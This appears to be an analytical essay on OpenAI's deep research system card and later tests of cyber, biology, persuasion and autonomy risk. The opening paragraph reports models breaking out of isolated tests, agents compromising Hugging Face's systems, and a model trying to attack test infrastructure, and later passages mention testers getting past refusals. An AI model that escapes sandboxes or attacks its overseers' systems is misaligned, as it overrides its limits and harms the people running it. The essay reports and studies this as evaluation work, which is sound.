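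Cutting models off from the internet during tests has proved difficult. In a 2026 notice about tests by outside organizations, OpenAI disclosed that its models had accessed the public internet during CTF-style tests that the security firm Irregular had meant to isolate. In a separate incident, agents working on a test called ExploitGym compromised the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI later used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Testers of 2026 models therefore have to consider that a model may break out of the exercise to get a better result, in addition to the 2025 worry that it would read somebody's write-up.

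### From CTF scores to Medium

Medium depends on how much faster a model makes human attackers, yet the CTF tests involved no people and measured no time savings.

The beta framework sketches more direct tests. In one, people would enter a hacking challenge with help from a version of ChatGPT that could run commands on the vulnerable machine, and the testers would measure how much this help raised their scores. In another, cybersecurity professionals would look for bugs in badly configured web servers with help from a GPT model, and the testers would count how many more bugs they found. OpenAI gave these as illustrations and did not commit to running them, but either would have matched the definition more closely than the tests it reported for deep research.

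A rough calculation shows how the published scores might translate into time saved. It assumes that an operator gives equally long tasks to the model first, then does by hand the ones it fails. It ignores the time the model takes and any help its failed attempts might give. If the model solves 47% of the tasks, as deep research did with professional challenges offline, 53% of the work remains and the operator is 1.9 times as fast. At the collegiate rate of 55%, the operator is 2.2 times as fast. The framework's example of a twofold saving falls between the two.

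The saving could be larger, because a failed attempt may still leave behind useful code or a good idea. It could also be smaller, because the tasks a model can solve are probably the quicker ones, and someone has to check its work when there is no flag to prove success. The scores are therefore consistent with a Medium rating, but they don't show that it is correct.

The evidence that deep research had moved beyond Low is clearer. A Low model cannot carry out elements of a cyber operation in any meaningful way, and it gives attackers significant help only with tasks other than programming, such as translation. Deep research could find a weakness in a program, write the code to exploit it and retrieve the flag, and it did so in about half of the professional challenges without looking anything up. A model could be too capable for Low without doubling anyone's speed, and so fit neither definition.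 Rating such a model Medium is the cautious choice.

The argument still has a weakness, because OpenAI's lower threshold excludes merely discovering vulnerabilities, yet OpenAI acknowledges that existing CTFs mostly focus on discovery. Solvers must also exploit the vulnerabilities to get the flag, but a deliberately broken system may require less exploitation than a working company network would.

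OpenAI would have rated deep research Medium with or without contamination from hints on the web. The offline scores met its indicator threshold for Medium, and the browsing scores, though inflated by contamination, still fell short of the threshold for High.

OpenAI published neither threshold. If the threshold for High were a pass@12 score on professional challenges alone, it would have to be above 70%. An earlier commentary, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the beta version overall but called it "very vague" in several places and noted that it depended on the company honouring its spirit.

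### The case against High

A High rating requires a model to develop valuable exploits against well-defended targets or carry out a complete operation, which is much more than solving isolated puzzles. OpenAI gives the example of an exploit that takes over an iPhone without the owner clicking on anything. No CTF score could establish that a model can do this, because CTF systems are made vulnerable on purpose.

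OpenAI described how CTFs differ from real attacks. A CTF player has a single, well-defined task, a hint about how to approach it and little to lose by failing. The player knows that a vulnerability exists, and the path to the flag is linear. A real attacker may have to link several vulnerabilities over a long operation while avoiding detection and working within the limits of the network. The attacker must also understand the situation well enough to choose the next move and identify which of many weaknesses matter. Most CTFs test only a small part of one of these skills. On this basis, OpenAI wrote that it did not believe releasing the model posed "a significant risk to the general public".

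The list is accurate, but by itself it shows only that CTFs are a poor test for High, because a test that leaves out long operations can't measure whether a model is bad at them. Deep research's failures are better evidence. After OpenAI removed the contaminated attempts, the model solved professional challenges in fewer than one in five of the remaining attempts, even though it had a hint and knew that a flaw was there. It is unlikely to reliably find flaws in well-defended systems, where it would have neither advantage.

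However, OpenAI's warning that its results are lower bounds also applies here. The company adjusted the settings and available tools by hand to get better results from the pre-mitigation model without browsing, but did not do this for the browsing runs. The "most generous estimate", under which deep research still fell short of High, is therefore generous about contamination but less so about how much further tuning could have improved the results.

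The product's design is another reason to think the release was safe. In the tests, the model had a machine equipped with attack tools and could send commands to its target. The launched product's sandbox had no internet access, so a user could not have it break into a company's server. The model could still analyse a program or write exploit code, but the user would have to run the attack. The main question for this product was therefore how much deep research could help a person, which makes the missing measurement of human uplift more important.

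OpenAI's measures against serious cyber threats also included hunting for and tracking high-priority adversaries, sharing intelligence about them and disrupting their activity. Such monitoring suits a Medium rating, where the worry is that existing attackers will get more done, but it would be less reassuring for a model that could complete an attack before anyone noticed.

Defenders can use the same skills. OpenAI had observed that, with enough engineering, existing models could make code safer, prevent intrusions and help analyse malware. It did not lower the cybersecurity rating because of these benefits, but said they might influence later safety decisions. This makes sense because helping defenders does not make a model less capable when an attacker uses it.

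### The tests that followed

OpenAI promised three improvements to its cybersecurity tests, partly because of deep research's scores. It would expand its set of CTFs, which it still considered a useful but incomplete signal. It would write small challenges that imitate particular behaviours from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques real attackers use. It would also build a cyber range, a simulated computer network where a model can attempt a whole operation, such as stealing intellectual property, running a ransomware attack, or committing sabotage or fraud.

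The range was the most important of the three because it tests almost directly for complete operations, one of the two routes to High. It can include defences, irrelevant machines and long sequences of steps, which CTFs mostly lack. When the testers have built a private network and published nothing about it, the model cannot look up a solution, and browsing becomes part of a realistic attack. According to OpenAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) enabled internet access in some of its range tests so that agents could find their own tools, as a real attacker would.

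Scores on both kinds of test have since risen sharply. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a CTF test in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. GPT-5's score was lower than any of deep research's scores on its main CTF tests, most likely because OpenAI had changed the challenges or the scoring. The figures can therefore be used to compare GPT-5 with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but not to measure progress since February. OpenAI told Axios that it was now planning as though each new model could reach High.

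A year later, a model had completed the kind of operation that CTFs could not represent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests in AISI's hardest cyber range, which simulates novel attacks on a well-defended corporate network. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the last one, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every test.

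OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings have risen accordingly. It first treated a model as High in February 2026, and in March GPT-5.4 became the first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). In September it released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as its first model at Critical. OpenAI had rewritten the framework to allow such releases once safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, also meet the Critical threshold, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

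## The biological rating and the warning about novices

OpenAI rated deep research Medium for CBRN threats because it found that the system could help experts with "the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat". It also warned that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with creating a known biological threat, a capability that would raise their rating to High. OpenAI expected models to reach that level in the near future.

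A footnote in OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes novices as people with "basic relevant training", in line with the beta framework's definition of High. OpenAI applies the warning to its models in general and does not specify which tests caused the concern, so readers have to judge that from the scores.

The scores are good evidence that deep research had a great deal of specialist knowledge, but much weaker evidence of what a novice could do with it, because no novices took part in the tests. When researchers later tested 153 novices in a real laboratory, access to models of the same generation did not measurably raise the share who completed the main tasks.

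### The six biology tests

OpenAI focused on chemical and biological threats because they have the lowest barriers to entry in the CBRN category, but it mostly tested biology. All six tests in its main list are biological. It also ran a set of chemistry questions, but only for context, and did not publish the result.

| Test | Task | Human score | Deep research's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Write detailed answers about creating a biological threat | None published | Research version: above 20% in every category. Released version: 0% on physical steps, because it refused |
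| Virology troubleshooting | Answer 350 multiple-choice questions, with images | 40% (average) | Research version: 62%. Released version: 55% |
| BioLP-Bench | Give short answers to 800 questions about 11 laboratory procedures | 38.4% (experts) | Above the expert score |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Explain how to correct errors in laboratory procedures (108 questions) | 42% (median expert), 54% (expert consensus) | Released version: 27–28% |
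| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about unwritten know-how | 63% (80th-percentile PhD), 80% (expert consensus) | 68–72% |
| WMDP Biology | Answer 1,520 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge | None published | 90% |

The long-form questions come closest to a real request for help with a weapon. OpenAI wrote them with Gryphon Scientific, which has experience with dangerous biological agents in national security work. They cover sensitive information about every stage from the first idea to the use of a weapon. OpenAI's o1-preview model, without safety measures, graded the answers against detailed rubrics, and OpenAI checked its grading with a biosecurity expert. There is no human score for comparison, so it is hard to tell how useful an answer that scored 20% would be. OpenAI considered the test close to saturation, the point at which it can no longer measure much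 further progress, so some scores were probably well above 20%.

Most of the other tests concern practical laboratory work. ProtocolQA questions are based on published procedures with a serious error added. Each question describes the result, and the test-taker must work out how to fix the procedure. OpenAI removed the multiple-choice options to make the test harder and more realistic. It also had 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience take the test. The tacit-knowledge questions cover what people normally learn by trying a procedure themselves or knowing someone in the field.

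Contamination from browsing was a smaller problem here than in the hacking tests. The virology and tacit-knowledge questions had never been online. On the three published tests, browsing changed the released model's score by no more than three percentage points.

### Which scores support the warning

The best support for the warning comes from BioLP-Bench and the tacit-knowledge test. On BioLP-Bench, deep research did better than experts at working out what had gone wrong in an experiment. On the tacit-knowledge test, which covers an area where novices are supposed to be at the greatest disadvantage, it outscored at least four in five of the PhD-level experts.

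The virology score is compatible with a low risk, although it looks just as alarming. According to the o3 system card, in which OpenAI published the 40% human average, even GPT-4o scored above that average, and OpenAI had rated GPT-4o Low for CBRN. The size of the improvement is more informative, since the research version of deep research scored 21% higher than GPT-4o. WMDP adds less evidence because o1 and o3-mini had already reached 86%.

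The ProtocolQA result suggests the opposite. The released model scored only about two-thirds as high as the median expert. The test resembles a real request for help in an important way, because it doesn't supply a list of possible answers. But the model beat the experts on BioLP-Bench, which also requires short written answers. The difference may come from the choice of questions. All 800 BioLP-Bench questions are drawn from 11 procedures, so knowing a few procedures well could raise the score considerably. OpenAI regarded ProtocolQA as more diverse and better verified, which makes the poor result harder to dismiss.

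Expert scores don't clearly show how much a model could help novices. A model can know less than an expert and still know far more than a student, so scoring below experts does not make it harmless. But if it answers most troubleshooting questions wrong, a student may not be able to tell which answers to trust. The relevant comparison for the High rating is between novices who use the model and similar novices who have only a search engine.

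Frequent mistakes are less of an obstacle to an expert, who can reject bad suggestions and use good ones. That makes the Medium rating the easier claim to accept, but it is still an inference, because OpenAI did not report comparing how experts plan with and without deep research. It had run that kind of comparison for GPT-4o, with both experts and novices.

### What experts concluded from using the model

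OpenAI also examined the other route to High, which is helping an expert develop a new kind of threat. It asked biosecurity experts from Signature Science to explore new designs with the research version of deep research. They found it meaningfully better than o1 at reasoning about novel ideas. o1 was good at collecting relevant knowledge, while deep research could connect knowledge from scattered sources and apply it in new ways. But it gave no answer that the experts judged both novel and technically feasible, and none of the 31 design scenarios analyzed reached High or Critical.

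Falling short of High in all 31 scenarios makes frequent success unlikely but doesn't rule out occasional success. If the model had a 9% chance of reaching High in each independent scenario, it would still fall short in all 31 about 5% of the time (0.91³¹). The model's failure to combine novelty with feasibility is therefore more reassuring than the count alone, because it identifies something the model was bad at.

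After seeing the test results and making limited use of both versions of the model, a different set of experts judged that the average novice "would not be fully enabled" to create a biological threat. This is weaker reassurance than it may appear, because a model could meaningfully help a novice without fully enabling one, and a determined or unusually able novice might get further than the average. The judgement is compatible with OpenAI's warning, since both imply that the model is below High but not that it is far below.

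### Why refusals did not lower the rating

The released model refused the long-form questions so reliably that it scored 0% on the physical steps, yet OpenAI kept its rating at Medium. OpenAI did not explain why, but the model's performance on other tests may be the reason. On ProtocolQA, it did better than any other model OpenAI tested. On WMDP it matched the research version at 90%, and on virology it scored only seven points lower.

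These questions resemble ordinary scientific work, and a model that refused them would be of little use to biologists. But someone planning an attack could also ask them. The refusals might block a request for a complete plan but still let an expert who already had one get plenty of help with a failed experiment. Outside testers also got past some of deep research's refusals, although OpenAI reported this for its safety tests in general, not for biology specifically.

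OpenAI had little to gain by arguing for a Low rating. A Medium rating did not restrict the release, and a lower one would have required the company to claim that its refusals were reliable enough to prevent meaningful help even to experts.

It matters more whether the research version was already High. OpenAI described its scores as a lower bound on what its models could do and said the models were on the cusp of the next level, so it is possible that better prompting or further training would have revealed a model already above the threshold. If so, the case for release would have depended entirely on refusals and monitoring.

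### Radiological and nuclear tests

The CBRN rating depended on biology, and the evidence on radiological and nuclear threats was thinner. OpenAI used two sets of multiple-choice questions that a nuclear security researcher at MIT had written and never put online. On 222 questions about nuclear engineering, the released model with browsing scored about 3% higher than o1. On 87 harder questions requiring expert knowledge and calculation, it scored 74%, the best result of any model tested. OpenAI concluded that deep research could not meaningfully help anyone develop a radiological or nuclear weapon, partly because nuclear material and the facilities to process it are expensive, tightly controlled and hard to conceal. But OpenAI had used no classified information, so it could not properly assess some steps in weapons development, and it acknowledged that a comprehensive evaluation would require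 the US Department of Energy. The physical barriers are therefore a better reason for confidence than the scores, at least for nuclear weapons.

### From "on the cusp" to High

In April 2025, two months after the deep research system card, OpenAI found that the finished o3 was still below High and repeated the warning about novices almost word for word. It added that helping experts posed a limited risk because they already knew so much, but that the ability to help them might be an early sign of what later models could do.

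One o3 result briefly strengthened the warning. A version of o3 trained not to refuse scored 43% on ProtocolQA with browsing, just above the median expert's 42%. When OpenAI reported the test again in July, it had lowered that score after further work to remove contamination, and every model was below the median expert.

OpenAI had already made a firmer forecast on 18 June, when it announced that it expected upcoming models to reach High in biology. It acknowledged that its assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions about the bioweaponization pathways" and could not definitively predict misuse. It planned to invest in studies of novices attempting harmless substitutes for dangerous laboratory work, but intended to add safeguards without waiting for the results.

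Those safeguards included training models to give general explanations while withholding the detail a novice would need. Monitoring systems would block suspicious answers and pass some cases to human reviewers. OpenAI had already introduced early versions with o3. According to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), OpenAI believed it needed "near perfection" and people who could act quickly on anything automatic detection missed.

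OpenAI first applied the new approach to one of its agents in July, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology. It did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It reasoned that each recent improvement might look minor by itself, but several together could put a model over the threshold.

The reasoning is sound, and it shows a weakness in comparing each model only with the one before it. Several small increases can add up to a large one even if no single comparison looks alarming. But this reasoning supports caution under uncertainty and does not establish that ChatGPT agent had crossed the threshold.

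The test results were mixed. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on the virology questions, and scored below the expert consensus on tacit knowledge. Eight people from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found it about as capable as o3 except on tasks that required finding and combining many sources. It answered four of ten such questions correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had deliberately picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so this small comparison favours ChatGPT agent.

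SecureBio also tested whether an agent could help a malicious user obtain dangerous biological material, which OpenAI had not reported testing for o3 Operator. ChatGPT agent partly succeeded and got past an error that had commonly stopped earlier models.

Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the model trained not to refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience, by reducing days of research to minutes. Less experienced users would still need practical skill and judgement. Some of the model's mistakes could have wasted months of work and thousands of dollars, even for a fairly experienced person. The experts were most worried about a resourceful novice who persisted despite these obstacles.

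The forecast therefore came true in how OpenAI treated its models, though it is less certain that the models themselves had reached the predicted capability. There is a good practical case for acting before that is certain. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* argues that companies should develop safeguards before trials reveal an urgent need for them, partly to gain experience. It also calls for more trials, ideally every six months, because rigorous long-term studies do not fit commercial release schedules.

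### What novices gained at a computer

A model's test score translates into uplift only if a novice can ask the right question, give the model enough context, recognize a bad answer and carry out a good one by hand. The novice must also achieve more than they could have with the internet alone. Most of the tests in OpenAI's February system card measure only whether a model can answer a question that an expert has already written. Later studies examined more of these steps.

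The strongest evidence of uplift comes from work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with or without access to AI models. The models included o3 and Google's deep research product, which was limited to one request an hour. The novices had up to 13 hours for some tasks. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and more than 17% with AI.

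The study's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of a correct answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy itself rose from 5% to 17%, about a 3.4-fold increase. That is still a large effect, and even the lower end of the odds ratio's 95% confidence interval was 2.63.

On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts who had only the internet scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The comparison is not quite even, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while Zhang and colleagues designed the study to give novices ample time.

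The models often scored higher alone than novices did using AI. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, while novices using AI averaged 25.3%. This is direct evidence of a gap between a model's knowledge and what an untrained person gets out of it. The gap may narrow as people learn to use the tools, or as the tools become easier to use, even if the models' knowledge of biology doesn't improve.

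The one clear exception to this benefit was a long virology task, on which novices scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it, a difference too small to be meaningful. The researchers thought this might be because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so no one had to search for it. If so, much of the help AI offered on such tasks was in finding the right source, which deep research was built to do.

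Among participants with AI access, 89.6% gave no indication of trouble getting past the models' safeguards. That figure covers models from several companies, so it cannot be applied directly to deep research's 0% on the long-form questions. But it suggests that a model that refuses explicit requests for weapons-related help may still answer many useful questions.

### What novices gained in a laboratory

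The largest laboratory trial gave a much less alarming result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI. The models included o3, and the researchers had the companies' safety classifiers turned off. Participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions and attempt five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus.

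The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that some practical skills are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text.

People with AI still did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and finished a cell-culture task about six days sooner on average. Combining evidence from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The researchers had not originally planned this combined analysis, so it is better for estimating the size of an effect than for proving that one exists.

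This trial is the closest available check on the "on the cusp" warning, because the AI group could use the finished version of the model on which OpenAI had built deep research. Given its results, a dramatic increase in novices' success is unlikely, but a modest one is possible. OpenAI never specified how much help counts as meaningful, so even a more precise estimate would not have settled whether these models should be rated High.

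Very few people in either group finished the core tasks, which made the trial much less sensitive than its designers had intended. They had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues report that the respondents' forecasts were also too high, at 12% without AI and 27% with it.

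That error is instructive because the forecasters faced much the same problem as OpenAI. They had to predict whether a person would succeed in a laboratory from what was known about the models, which had impressive test scores. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes that o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Even with help from a model that scores this well, most novices may be unable to finish the work.

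It is less clear whether the trial overestimated or underestimated the real danger. The trial gave participants a working laboratory and materials, and it separated and simplified some of the work. An actual attacker would have to manage without that help. But participants could not study outside the sessions, received only four hours of training in using AI, and had to stop after eight weeks, while a motivated group could study, train and work for longer.

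### Was practical skill the obstacle?

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) is a reanalysis that challenges a common explanation for the result, that novices failed because text cannot teach manual skill. The three worked with others at SecureBio and the research organization RAND to examine the participants' AI conversations and notebooks. They looked at a task in which people had to choose materials at a computer before doing any laboratory work.

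By their final attempt, 27 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested any materials were using the wrong combination, and four more were using the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them completed the task. The original analysis had seemed to show a large barrier at the laboratory bench because it counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones.

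The success rate in the laboratory was therefore as high as 41%, not the 21% suggested by the original count. This may overstate how well the others would have done, since people who made the right choice on a computer may also have been better at laboratory work. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. They also found that newer models are much better at handling poorly written prompts, which novices tend to produce.

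This changes what the 2025 trial implies for later models. Better answers would have made little difference if lack of manual skill had caused nearly all the failures, but if wrong answers caused many of them, a more accurate model could help considerably even if it taught technique no better. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak protection.

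Smaller studies also broadly found larger effects on planning than on physical work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two trials that Anthropic, another AI developer, ran in 2025. In the planning trial, people using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 model scored 2.53 times as high as those without it, and Sonnet 4 users scored 1.70 times as high. The laboratory study, which had only eight participants, found no evidence of uplift.

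Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either the company's Beam model or a competitor, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither gave material uplift. The trial had few participants and one extreme result, and it showed no statistically significant difference. Comparing two models can show whether a new one adds to the existing risk, but it gives little evidence of how much either adds to an internet search.

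The people in these trials may not be the ones who would benefit most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. OpenAI's definition of High describes a similar group. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed the benefit of AI, but they could check this on only one task, and most of their participants had very little experience.

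### Newer models

OpenAI still tests models with set questions, but it now uses other kinds of tests too. ProtocolQA and a virology troubleshooting test both appear in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes added tests, including one in which a model must predict the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments and another in which it carries out as much as it can of a simulated laboratory workflow. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data, including the failed experiments and ambiguous images that scientific papers tend to leave out.

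These tests address a weakness of the 2025 set, but they still measure the model's performance rather than a novice's. Reflection has begun laboratory trials with more capable models, which could provide the missing comparison.

Safeguards have also become more important. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's model was highly capable in biology, but not distinctly more capable than its predecessors. An early version rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening when the separate blocking systems were switched off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request in the test. The versions with full production safeguards had refused such requests throughout.

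## The Medium ratings for persuasion and autonomy

OpenAI also rated deep research Medium for persuasion and for model autonomy. The autonomy rating follows fairly directly from the model's success at well-specified coding tasks. The persuasion rating fits the test scores too, but OpenAI defended it partly with facts about the product, such as its speed and usage limits. The company could change these at any time, and soon did. Seven weeks after publishing the system card, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework and split autonomy into three parts.

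### Three tests of persuasion

The main test, ChangeMyView, is based on a Reddit forum of the same name with 4 million members. People post an opinion, for example that guests should take off their shoes indoors, and others try to change their minds. OpenAI collected posts and persuasive human replies from the forum, then had its models write replies to the same posts. Human graders scored the replies for persuasiveness from 1 to 5, completing 3,000 evaluations.

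A model's percentile on this test is the probability that a random reply from the model scores higher than a random human reply. Deep research ranked at about the 80th to 90th percentile, as did the other models OpenAI tested. None passed the 95th percentile, which OpenAI associated with performing far better than people.

That is well above typical human writing, the standard for Medium. But the graders judged how persuasive a reply seemed, not whether it changed their own minds. A grader who never held the opinion under attack may give a well-organized argument a 4 even if it wouldn't persuade the original poster.

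The other two tests are conversations with GPT-4o. In MakeMePay, the tested model plays a con artist and GPT-4o plays someone who has just received $100 and should use it rationally. Deep research got a payment in 36% of the games. In MakeMeSay, the model has to get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword, such as "crate", without making it suspicious. The model loses if GPT-4o can identify the codeword afterwards. Deep research won 24% of these games, fewer than GPT-4o won in the same role and far fewer than o3-mini, which won 62%.

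A chatbot is a questionable stand-in for a human victim, and OpenAI treated both games as background to the main test. But the results suggest that deep research was not unusually good at manipulation in conversation. On MakeMeSay, it scored lower than o3-mini, which was already available to anyone who wanted a manipulative chatbot.

OpenAI may have underestimated the model in two ways. First, it published results only for the released version, reasoning that because this version did not refuse the tasks, its results showed the most the model could do. But safety training can make a model less manipulative without making it refuse, and OpenAI noted that safety measures might reduce manipulation in MakeMePay. Second, it turned off browsing for both games because they required no outside information. A real con artist might well use this product's main strength, research, to learn about the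 victim first.

### Price and speed as evidence

In explaining the rating, OpenAI acknowledged that deep research wrote "impressive structured arguments", but argued that a "high-compute, high-latency model with low rate limits" was poorly suited to mass persuasion. It argued that a propagandist would probably prefer something cheaper, faster and less wordy.

This was a reasonable description of the product. A report could take half an hour, and when the system card came out, Willison (2025) listed monthly limits of 10 queries for subscribers paying $20 and 120 for those paying $200. That is $2 and about $1.67 per query. But these prices would not have stopped a well-funded campaign. A hundred of the larger subscriptions would have provided 12,000 queries a month for $20,000, unless OpenAI noticed and closed the accounts.

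A campaign could also use deep research once to find the strongest argument and supporting facts, then have a cheap, fast model rewrite them for thousands of different people. The limits would restrict the number of reports but not the number of messages based on them.

The limits also changed quickly. At launch, OpenAI promised a faster and cheaper version. On 24 April 2025, it introduced one based on o4-mini, a smaller model, and raised the monthly allowances to 25 and 250 queries, with 5 for free users. The cost per query on the $200 subscription fell to 80 cents, although queries beyond the full version's limit went to the lighter one. The Decoder's *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models* reports that OpenAI later offered deep research models to developers through its API. An API makes large-scale use easier because programs can send requests automatically.

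OpenAI's original wording had caused confusion by suggesting that the company's research on persuasion was connected to its decision about whether to offer deep research through the API. According to TechCrunch, OpenAI said this was a mistake and revised the document to separate the two.

Price and speed affect whether a release is safe, but they do not belong in a rating of what a model can do. An argument is just as persuasive if it took half an hour to write. The beta framework blurred this distinction because its post-mitigation score covered the model together with its safeguards, and a usage limit can be a safeguard. Including the limit in the rating is defensible only if OpenAI reconsiders the rating when it raises the limit.

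Version 2 of the framework handles this better. OpenAI assesses capabilities and safeguards in separate reports, and lists rate limits among the access conditions that could protect against malicious users. A significant change in how OpenAI offers a model can also require a new assessment.

The facts about the product probably made little difference to the rating, because nothing in the three tests came close to showing the country-wide influence that a High rating requires. The comparison with o3-mini was also a better argument than price, because it would still hold if deep research became cheap.

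OpenAI was reconsidering its persuasion tests because real persuasion also depends on how people personalize content, distribute it and present it over time. The influence operations it had detected on its platform often involved repeated exposure or emotional reliance, which tests of single replies can't measure. Meanwhile, it trained its reasoning models to refuse some political persuasion tasks and stepped up its investigations of suspected influence operations and improper political activity.

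### What the coding tests measured

For autonomy, OpenAI relied on the coding criterion for Medium, citing in particular a score of 68% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had released that benchmark six months earlier with *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which described the ability to complete software engineering tasks autonomously as "a key component" of Medium.

| Test | Task | Deep research's result |
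|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported problems in real open-source software (477 tasks) | 68% |
| SWE-Lancer, coding tasks | Complete programming jobs that companies had paid freelancers to do | 46–49% |
| SWE-Lancer, management tasks | Choose the best of several proposed solutions to such a job | 47–51% |
| OpenAI internal code changes | Reproduce changes that OpenAI employees had made to the company's code | 30% above o1 |
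| OpenAI interview questions | Answer 97 multiple-choice questions and solve 18 coding problems | 78% and 79% |
| MLE-bench | Win at least a bronze medal in machine-learning competitions (75 competitions) | 11% |

In SWE-bench Verified, the model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, then edits the files. Hidden automated tests check whether the change works. OpenAI had people screen out tasks with vague descriptions or tests that rejected correct solutions. The 68% is a pass@1 score, which measures success on a single attempt.

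OpenAI reported an improvement of 20% over o1, but the two models used different scaffolds, the software that lets a model work on a task. The o1 scaffold mainly had the model propose complete fixes, while the newer one let a model edit and debug its work repeatedly, so some of the improvement may have come from the scaffold. This hardly matters for the Medium rating, since a model that needs simple tools to do the tasks still has the capability.

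Professional engineers wrote SWE-Lancer's tests to run the whole application much as a user would, which makes it harder for a model to pass by satisfying a narrow check. Without browsing, deep research solved nearly three times as many of the coding tasks as o1. Every model still earned well below the $500,800 that freelancers would have received for all the work.

The internal test uses pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. OpenAI restored its code to the state before an employee's change, described what was needed, and had the model write the change. Deep research did better than any other model OpenAI tested. The wording "exceeds o1 by 30%" could mean 30 percentage points or 30% of o1's score. If o1 had scored 10%, for example, deep research would have scored 40% under the first reading and 13% under the second.

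OpenAI turned off browsing for this test because it was concerned that its private code might leak onto the internet. An agent that reads confidential code and browses the web could send some of that code outside the company in a search or page request. OpenAI therefore did not test the browsing version of the product on these tasks. Access to public documentation might have raised the model's score slightly, but the model could not have found the answers because the code was not online.

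OpenAI also tested deep research on steps a model would need to take to acquire resources and run copies of itself, much as it had tested GPT-4o. Each subtask was a simplified version of a full task or one step of it, and deep research did significantly better on them than o1 and o3-mini. OpenAI did not base the Medium rating on these results, and success at separate steps would not have shown that the model could reliably complete the whole process.

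### Why OpenAI stopped short of High

OpenAI concluded that deep research could not do the open-ended machine-learning work that High requires, because it did poorly on tests of realistic research.

MLE-bench, the clearest example, consists of past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best model for a given dataset. In one, competitors build a system that identifies a chemical from a rotated image of its molecule. The tested model gets a computer with a graphics processor and 24 hours to design, train and improve a solution. Deep research won a medal in 11% of the competitions, or about eight out of 75, and browsing made no difference.

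This is good evidence of a gap between fixing code and doing research, but its size is uncertain. OpenAI tested the other models on MLE-bench with AIDE, an agent for machine-learning tasks, but tested deep research with its own software for editing and debugging files. Deep research might have won more medals with software better suited to the benchmark.

The internal code changes are closer than the Kaggle tasks to OpenAI's definition of High, whose example is a pull request that trains a new model, so deep research's lead on them could seem more worrying than its Kaggle result. However, the model received a written description of each change, which someone had already decided was worth making. Research also requires choosing the problem and noticing when an approach is failing.

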